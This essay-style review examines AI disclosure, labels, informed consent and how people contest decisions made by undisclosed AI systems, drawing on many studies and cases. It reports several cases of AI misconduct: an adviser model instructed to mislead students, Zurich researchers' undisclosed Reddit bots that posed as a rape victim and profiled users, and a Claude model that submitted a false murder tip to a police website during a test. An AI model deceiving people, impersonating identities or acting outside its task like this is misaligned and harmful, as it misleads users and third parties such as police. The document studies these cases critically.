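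Sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that labels did not help people tell true claims from false ones. People were not very good at this with or without labels. At these levels of sensitivity, and given the participants' general tendency to disbelieve, a typical reader would reject about three-quarters of the false claims but also nearly 60% of the true ones.

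Unlike in the invented example, response bias did not change, because two shifts roughly cancelled out. People who saw labels rejected more of the claims that came with an AI picture, both false ones (84.9%, up from 82.1%) and true ones. They also believed more of the false claims that came with ordinary photographs.

The labels applied to the pictures, but participants had to judge the claims. An AI label doesn't help against the old trick of putting a false caption on a real photograph, yet people seem to have taken the absence of a label as reassurance. They also relied on labels in the third group, where many were wrong.

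How badly it works to treat an AI label as a warning depends on the mix of posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they made their own by rewriting the captions of false ones. A reader who relied on the label would do better than their participants did on a feed where nearly every realistic AI picture illustrates a false claim, but her results would get worse as honest uses of AI pictures became more common.

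Labels didn't settle people's doubts about the pictures either. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67% said afterwards they had noticed AI pictures without one. The question was rather suggestive, but closer attention probably wouldn't produce so many false memories.

In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had rewritten all of them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. People therefore became less sensitive to the difference between the two, which a general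 increase in suspicion can't explain because it would have lowered the ratings of both.

The researchers suggest that readers think of AI as objective but cold, so a false claim that sounds factual becomes more believable when it is associated with a machine, while a good explanation loses the authority of a human expert. They add that attitudes to AI are comparatively favourable in China, which might be why studies elsewhere have not found the same effect. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down accurate posts more sharply when they saw the notice.

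A simpler explanation may be that the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had tested the posts beforehand and kept accurate ones that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Less confident readers would have rated both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, which is the pattern the researchers found. Eight posts on two topics are too few to decide between the explanations. Either way, though, readers who knew the source judged the posts less well than readers who didn't.

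### Looking things up

A label could still be useful if it prompts people to check the answer. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which studies often conflate. Someone can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or look it up and miss the mistake. Credibility ratings are a poor measure of verification.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, measured something close to it. They recruited 40 people on and around a research campus to read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. After each article, readers could spend a token to see where the story came from. In the first of three sessions, nobody saw a disclosure. In the other two, one group saw one line saying that AI was used, and the other saw a paragraph that described what AI had done, said that human editors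 had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Readers checked the source of 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% with the single-line disclosure and 46% with the paragraph. This is the most encouraging result in this section because checking a source is a step towards catching an error, and people did it more often when they knew about the AI.

The increase could have come largely from the order of the sessions, because the session without disclosures always came first. The researchers had told readers that tokens were limited, although readers could have used one on every article. People who think their supply is limited may well save tokens early on and use them later. Eight participants said they had used a token because they had reached the last article, and four had wanted to see how the tokens worked. Only four mentioned AI as a reason, while 22 mentioned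 interest in the topic.

A token revealed only the original news organisation's logo and headline, so readers could not compare the two texts. The researchers did not measure whether anyone found a mistake. The disclosures also put readers off subscribing. Half would have subscribed after the first session, compared with 28% after sessions with the detailed paragraph. A publisher might decide that the extra checking wasn't worth the lost subscriptions.

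Prajod and colleagues analyzed only the 34 participants who had paid attention to the disclosure. They excluded six who had missed it or not read it in at least one session, even though it was at the top of the article and they had been told to read it first.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People who use the same system repeatedly can also find its errors by learning from experience how often it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. In the first two of four experiments, 251 students answered 30 questions on their own, then discussed five of them with an adviser before answering again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct.

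Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows the share who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
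|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Even with feedback, most students followed the adviser that had just misled them four times in a row.

Each student had been very unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easy. So in the third experiment, Jones and colleagues used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. They also randomly chose which students got feedback. Among students who got feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer to an adviser with a perfect record, and 21% gave it up to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

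These students had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the first conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 88% if it was arguing for the truth and 54% if it wasn't. Those conversations were about questions on which the students had felt confident. Many of them resisted a false answer but drew no conclusion about the adviser, and trusted it as much as before on a question they knew less about.

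The experiments cannot show whether the students would have been more careful if they had known that the adviser was AI. In the first two, the instructions referred only to "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. In the fourth, people recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant, again without being told which. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly, perhaps because it produced long messages so quickly. Of those who had talked to a person, 53% thought they had been talking to an AI.

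Only nine people mistook the AI for a human. They were more likely to follow it than the others were (89% against 69%), but in so small a group that difference could easily be chance. Everyone in the fourth experiment also received feedback, so nobody who recognised the AI had to judge its answers without it. The students in the earlier experiments probably recognised their adviser as AI about as often. If so, most of them knew what it was and still could not tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one.

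Participants in the fourth experiment trusted the AI more than people. Across all conversations, the AI's answer prevailed 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. In the sales calls and the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people who knew about the AI relied on it less. The difference may depend largely on the task, since few people expect a chatbot to be worse than a stranger at probability questions. Labeling this kind of advice as AI-generated could therefore increase reliance on it, even when it is wrong.

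People can learn from feedback that an answer was wrong, but to blame the right source they also have to know what kind of adviser gave it. Players in the investment game did not know this. The students had only one adviser, so they always knew which adviser to blame. Someone who loses money on advice from an undisclosed AI may decide to avoid the employee whose name was on the email.

People also did not learn from feedback why the adviser was wrong. The adviser that was always wrong had been instructed to mislead, but people who encountered it thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation. Someone who blames honest mistakes might double-check the difficult answers, but an adviser instructed to mislead could be wrong about the easy ones too.

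### Knowing less than the answer suggests

Someone who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to advice that they knew came from AI. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the advice was nearly always wrong.

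In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time and those with AI only 3%. In another, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. People with AI, who knew all along that the advice came from a machine, got only 10% right but rated their confidence at 76.

Paying participants ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. In the experiment where participants were reminded of the payment before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People with the same payment but no AI declined 41% of the time. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared without being requested, as it does at the top of many search results.

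The questions were meant to defeat the AI, so these people were relying on a tool that probably serves them well elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on several newer models, which often got the easier ones right but all failed on the hardest. The experiments did not compare AI advice with the same answers from a human, so people might stop saying "I don't know" whenever anyone offers them an answer. That would hardly be more reassuring for someone who has to catch errors, because she is most likely to need a warning when she knows little about the subject, which is also when any confident answer is hardest to resist.

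Errors are also harder to catch when a chatbot speaks for a company or a hospital, because people reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind the answer. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The customer could have found the error by checking the chatbot's answer against the website, but people seldom do this when both come from the same company.

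Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such advisers, so their review draws mostly on studies of related tasks, such as AI-assisted search and medical questions. The warnings easiest for an organisation to add had the weakest effects. In one study, medical students relied on ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false statements they read. In the terms used above, that looks like a change in bias without a gain in sensitivity.

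More specific information worked better. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. But explanations from the AI itself made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Knowing that AI wrote a report helps a reader check it if she also knows, for example, that language models invent references. Otherwise, she doesn't know where to start. Few AI labels include more than the fact that AI was involved, but a reader who sees one can look up how such systems usually fail.

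### A false tip in Philadelphia

An organisation can also catch an error without learning anything about its source. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

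The error did not harm the investigation, and nobody had needed to know that AI was behind it. But the police did not know that a company's model was filling in their forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then, 81 days had passed since the submission. The police went back to the website's records and found the tip only after Anthropic notified them.

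A tip in a spam folder looks like any other junk, and deleting it is usually the right response. If the police had known where this one came from, they could have searched for others like it, asked Anthropic what else the model had done, and warned other forces with similar websites. They also could not have relied on the filter a second time, since a better-written tip might have reached a detective. For nearly twelve weeks, only people who worked for the company testing the model were in a position to discover what it had done.

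## Consent when AI is not disclosed

The Philadelphia police could not decline to take part in Anthropic's test because they first heard of it nearly twelve weeks after the false tip was submitted. People usually catch a system's errors only after it has acted. Refusing consent is one of the few powers an ordinary person could have over a system before then, but they can use it only if someone asks for their consent.

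### What a valid yes requires

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) lists four core elements of informed consent in medicine: disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorization (the person's go-ahead). If a surgeon explains an operation in a language his patient doesn't speak, he has disclosed the facts, but the patient hasn't understood them. If he also tells her she will lose her bed unless she signs, her signature isn't voluntary.

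Consent requires disclosure and comprehension, and both are missing when a person isn't told that AI is involved. She may feel free because nobody is pressuring her, but she is only deciding whether to see her doctor or answer a stranger's comment. Nobody has offered her a choice about the AI, so she hasn't consented to it. Disclosure alone wouldn't always give her a real choice. For example, a job applicant who learns that a program will rank her can often refuse only by not applying.

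Someone can give informed consent to dealing with AI without agreeing to what it does with her data or to the purpose it serves. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with AI note-taking, in which software records a visit and drafts the doctor's notes.

| Patients' views | Share |
|---|---|
| Comfortable with their doctor using AI note-taking | 74.8% |
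| Comfortable with AI writing routine notes | 63.1% |
| Comfortable with AI helping to plan treatment | 42.7% |
| Comfortable with AI helping with diagnosis | 30.1% |
| Did not want the software's vendor to get their data | 59.2% |

A single tick box would hide most of these differences. The topic matters too. About a third of the patients said they would censor themselves about mental health while the software was running, and about half said they would do so about illegal activity. A patient who agrees at the start of a routine visit may feel differently when the conversation turns to one of these topics. These patients volunteered through a paid survey app, and more than four in five had finished college, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

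### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Software looked for posts with at least one positive word for some people and at least one negative word for others, and gave each post a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. The program only counted words, so few people would call it AI today, but it changed what people saw without their knowledge. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

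The researchers, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, wrote that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". This argument is weak on each of the four elements. Users who accept a general policy at sign-up do not learn that the company will one day filter their friends' posts by mood, and these users could not opt out of the experiment without leaving Facebook. Many would first have needed to learn that Facebook filtered their feed at all, which most of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed did not know.

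After the paper's publication in 2014 caused an uproar, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and opting out. But as a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the US rules for research on people. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics programme did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

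In *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) studied 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all, some were shocked that it could manipulate the feed, and others thought the experiment was no big deal. In a poll of *Guardian* readers, 61% said they were surprised and 66% said they were considering closing their accounts, though respondents were self-selected and those considering leaving may not have left. Facebook users could not find out whether they had been in the experiment, so they could not tell whether they had a personal reason to object.

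A consent form might not have satisfied the critics. *Untangling research and practice* argues that people were upset because of a growing discomfort with "big data" and Facebook's ordinary practices, and that researchers who focused on the missing consent procedures overlooked this. Someone who refused the experiment would still have seen a feed that week that Facebook had filtered for its usual purposes.

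### A notice at Koko

Koko, a mental health non-profit, lets people in distress exchange supportive messages with other users. In October 2022 it let helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received support this way. Rob Morris, a co-founder, described the trial on Twitter in January 2023 and wrote that it stopped working when people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users.

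Morris replied that each assisted message included the words "written in collaboration with kokobot", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that "people" in his tweet meant himself and his team. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* instead reported that users disliked the replies once they knew AI was involved. Koko had no plans to publish the study, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

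If Morris's account is correct, Koko did disclose the AI, but many people may not have understood the notice. On its page on the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A Koko bot also guided everyone through the service, so a user could easily have thought that "in collaboration with kokobot" meant the bot had passed the message on.

People also had little opportunity to refuse. Morris said they could decide whether to read a message. Someone who had just written down her most negative thought and asked for help could avoid the AI by leaving the reply unread, which is a lot to ask of a person in that state. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that Morris also argued that the trial was exempt from informed consent and pointed to the standard user agreement. Facebook's researchers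 had relied on much the same argument. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who tries out new technology on vulnerable people should "overly disclose" what they are doing.

### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments without notice on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans AI-generated comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). For some replies, the researchers first used other models to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

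In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them. Jaidka and Ahmed also counted 46% as targeting someone's identity, but that includes passing mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the AI exploited what it had guessed about a particular person.

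Members of the forum had agreed to argue with strangers, and a forum rule gave them good reason to expect those strangers to be human. They had not agreed to let a model profile them or to take part in an experiment. Labeling each comment as AI would have corrected the expectation of human strangers but not addressed the profiling or the experiment. Even then the label would have been only a partial fix, because agreeing to debate a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to hear it invent a sexual assault. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that disclosure rules alone can't remove the imbalance and that auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility.

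The researchers said that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Labeling every comment probably would have, but they could have asked for consent in a more general form. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article borrowed the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that when revealing a secret would defeat its purpose, one can still ask people whether they accept secrets of that type. The moderators said they were glad to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

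Other researchers have found workable ways to study persuasion with volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), every participant agreed to join a study, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers hid nothing about the AI and warned participants that what they read might be inaccurate. Before participants left, the researchers gave a correction to everyone the AI had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory. Volunteers may argue differently from people on a forum, so the Zurich team would have lost some realism by using them. The team could have accepted that loss, or asked the forum for permission and risked being refused.

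The Decoder reported that users had not noticed the bots and that the most successful version, which tailored its arguments to the individual, changed minds up to 18% of the time. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but also called the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

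Another reader of Retraction Watch asked why it mattered who wrote the comments, since the words themselves had the effect and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. This objection may hold for an argument from statistics, which readers can check no matter who posts it, but it is weaker for testimony. A reader who changes her mind because a rape survivor disagrees with her is relying on the survivor being real, even if the account uses a pseudonym.

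### Medical notes and messages

AI note-taking has already led to lawsuits over consent. A proposed class action alleges that Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego provider, recorded visits with an AI app called Abridge and falsely documented that patients had agreed (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The plaintiff learned of the recording by reading the notes from his own appointment, according to Becker's (*Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation (ArcaMax). In April 2026, patients filed a similar suit against two other California providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare (TechTarget).

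These are still allegations. If Sharp's records did contain false statements of consent, they would also have misled any auditor who used them to check whether patients had agreed. The patients can sue partly because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. That rule applies to recording, so it wouldn't help a patient whose doctor used AI to draft an email.

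In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues at Duke University's health system tested how people feel about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They had 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee read imaginary exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. Either a doctor or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers separately varied whether the reply came with a note crediting a human, a note crediting AI or no note.

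People were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with doctors' replies on a five-point scale. Labeling a reply as written by AI rather than by a human lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, regardless of who wrote it. The two effects appeared to be independent, so an honestly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled doctor's reply. A clinic might therefore lose very little satisfaction by disclosing its use of this AI.

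Satisfaction was about the same whether a message had no note or a note crediting a human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that says nothing leaves its patients with much the same belief as one that falsely says the doctor wrote the message.

Patients also ranked five possible notices. The most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This notice doesn't mention AI, and it credits the doctor with writing a message that a program may have drafted entirely. People may well prefer a reassuring notice, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether a notice informs them.

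### Whether people would have refused

Lawrence and colleagues asked patients more directly whether they would refuse AI note-taking, which satisfaction scores can't show. After a brief description, 84 of 103 patients consented. Only 57 did after a longer version that added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. At least 27 people, about a third of those who had first agreed, therefore changed their answer once they learned what the short version had left out.

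Patients refuse much less often in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, which covered more than 2.5 million uses of AI note-taking and found refusal rates below 0.5% where clinics used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. Real patients may mind less than people answering a survey, who lose nothing by refusing. But patients can easily miss a sign, and it is hard for them to turn down a request made in person. One physician in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The Kaiser figure is good evidence that few patients object under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that nearly all of them made an informed choice.

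Some doctors couldn't properly inform patients even if they disclosed the AI. Many physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a 2026 study, struggled to answer questions about where the data went and what a breach would mean. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some ward patients, such as those with dementia or delirium, probably can't consent at all.

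Companies sometimes point to people's approval afterwards, but this is not the same as consent. Koko's users rated the AI-assisted messages above purely human ones, but they were rating only the messages. About half of the people in the Facebook interviews came to appreciate the filter. They knew what they were approving, but by then the filter had been running for years.

Approval also depends on who is asked and when. Many of the Facebook participants were angry at first. People who leave a service in disgust don't fill in its satisfaction survey, and people who never find out about the AI can't approve or disapprove of it. A change of heart is also hard to interpret. Some of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment gave up their book after learning how the chatbot had steered them, but they may have still wanted the book and given it up because they were annoyed at the trick.

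Later approval is more useful for predicting what other people would want. If nearly everyone who learns about a system is content with it, a hospital has some reason to introduce it with a light notice, though that majority can't consent on behalf of the rest. The hospital has no such reason if a third change their minds, as in New York.

### Spell-checkers and automatic clicking

People don't ask permission before running a letter through a spell-checker, and they shouldn't have to. If every email, search result and photograph that involved AI came with a consent request, people would soon click "agree" without reading. They already do this with user agreements like the one Facebook relied on. The New York physician who doubted that patients could refuse face to face said that some also agree to forms before an appointment without reading them. Too many requests could leave people less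 informed, because the important ones would look like all the others. Requests also take time, and one physician, "counting every second of a visit", called consent plus an explanation a waste of it.

The usual answer is that people need to be told only material facts, meaning those that bear on their decision. Medical law already uses this idea. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The test was written for the risks of treatment, but it applies fairly naturally to AI. It would remove most pointless notices if someone could decide which facts are material.

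Asking people what they consider important doesn't narrow down what to disclose, because it is easy to call any fact important. In New York, 96% of patients said that how the audio was used mattered to their decision, 96% said that where it went mattered, and 98% said that who had access mattered. A better test is to give similar groups of people different information and see whether their choices differ. Telling people about an ordinary spell-checker, for example, would presumably change nobody's choice. The longer description in New York changed many answers, but it added several facts at once, so it's unclear whether patients were reacting to the AI, the storage or the companies.

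An organisation's reason for not disclosing AI can also show, without an experiment, that the AI's involvement was material to consent. The Zurich researchers said their study could not work if people knew about the AI, which in effect admits that the fact was material. The same is true of a company that hides its sales chatbot because customers would otherwise hang up. Explicit promises also make AI involvement material. It mattered at Koko, which advertised real people, and on the Reddit forum, which banned AI comments, even if it wouldn't have mattered elsewhere.

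A patient shouldn't need a good reason to prefer her doctor's own words, even though some people may choose out of prejudice once they know AI is involved. Duke's patients marked down good replies merely because a note credited AI, and a clinic might argue that it should withhold the note rather than indulge that prejudice. Employers sometimes hide applicants' names from recruiters for this reason, but they do so to protect applicants, who have a claim to fair treatment, and a clinic's software has no comparable claim on a patient.

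Averages can also hide individual reactions. One patient in New York was terrified that information about women's health could be used against her "in this political climate". A test based on what most people care about might miss her concern, which is why the second half of the Montgomery rule matters. Cavalier and colleagues mention a possible solution, letting patients choose whether to hear about AI use, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to carry out. It would spare people notices they don't want, but someone who opts out of hearing about AI-drafted emails may not expect the clinic to start using AI for diagnosis a year later.

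It also helps to judge each use of AI separately from what happens to the data. A spell-checker that runs on the doctor's own computer needs no notice. But if the spell-checker sends patients' letters to a company that trains its models on them, the patients should be told, even though the corrections themselves don't matter to them.

Where a fact is material, a clinic can still ask for consent in a less tiring way. Lawrence and colleagues suggest telling patients before the visit, when they have time to read, and confirming briefly in the room. Patients could also agree to AI notes for routine visits but not for mental health assessments, so the clinic wouldn't have to ask every time. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recommends a visible pause control for conversations that take an unexpected turn.

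Some people will ignore the message anyway, so the default determines whether their visits are recorded. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that patients opt in. With opt-in, a patient who never opens the email is not recorded, whereas with opt-out she would be.

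## Contesting decisions made by undisclosed systems

Someone who never had a chance to refuse a system can still challenge what it does to her. To succeed, she has to learn that someone made a decision about her, learn that software shaped it, get the reasons for it, find grounds to object, and reach a person who can change it. Most appeal procedures deal with the last three steps and are designed for people who already know what they are appealing against.

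The client who lost Medicaid home care made considerable progress in challenging the decision without knowing about the algorithm, but a cut in care is hard to miss, and most people have no lawyer or hearing. A rejected applicant who asks for reasons may hear that other candidates were stronger, which could simply restate the ranking. She cannot object to a method she has never heard of, so she looks for grounds in her own record. If she gets a review, the reviewer may consult the same score.

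A job applicant who doesn't know that software was involved in her rejection may also miss the deadline to complain. In the United States, someone who suspects discrimination in hiring usually has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. That period generally starts with the rejection, so an applicant who learns about the software two years later may be too late, though courts make some exceptions.

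### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make employers tell applicants about the software used to assess them. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

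Even when an employer does all this, a rejected applicant does not get her score or a reason for the rejection, and the law gives her no right to sue. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. For most people, opting out means not applying, and many might do that. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. An employer that wants a large pool of candidates therefore has a reason to keep its notice discreet.

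In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what applicants could find. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through company websites and job listings, about as long as a dedicated applicant might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
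|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit. Some statements that looked like notices were announcements that the company did not use such tools. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

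Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a hiring tool. It may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but prefer not to publish it. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put them somewhere hard to find. They call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

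Much of the uncertainty comes from how the city defined the tools. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two companies can rent the same program and only one of them owe its applicants a notice, depending on how each describes its own decision-making, which applicants can't check. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

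The study probably missed some notices because the students did not submit applications, so they would not have seen any sent afterwards. The employers it covered also hire mainly for professional jobs. Regardless of these limits, an applicant can't tell from a missing notice whether a program ranked her.

### What a published audit can tell an applicant

The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours different groups. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

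Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above that line as 96%, but nine out of 386 would leave nearly 98%.) The tools may be that fair, but employers may also have withheld poor results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have some reason to withhold a poor audit, because the city's fines for one continuing violation reach at most $547,500 a year, while publishing the audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

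Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose that in the example above another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. The audit would still report a ratio of 0.8, but the true ratio would be about 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios in published audits could often fall below 0.8 when they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was not recorded.

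By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, the researchers had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Not all of that software ranks people, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. An applicant looking for figures on how the tool performed when it assessed her might find that they were gone.

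Even a complete and accurate audit describes only groups. If it shows that a hiring tool advanced 40% of women last year, a rejected woman can't tell from that figure whether the tool misread her résumé. The figure might still help her lawyer if it is low enough, compared with the rate for other groups, to justify requesting more information.

The lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold takes an approach that would be more useful to individuals. It tests whether AI scoring falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on background and credit reports (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Under that act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of such a report before rejecting her because of it, and she can dispute errors with the company that compiled it. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see what the software recorded about them, a right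 Local Law 144 does not give them.

### Two complaints in two years

An applicant who suspects a breach of Local Law 144 can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such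 audits, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

So two complaints are very weak evidence of how many employers complied. Few applicants would have known there was anything to report, and a good share of those who called would not have managed to register a complaint.

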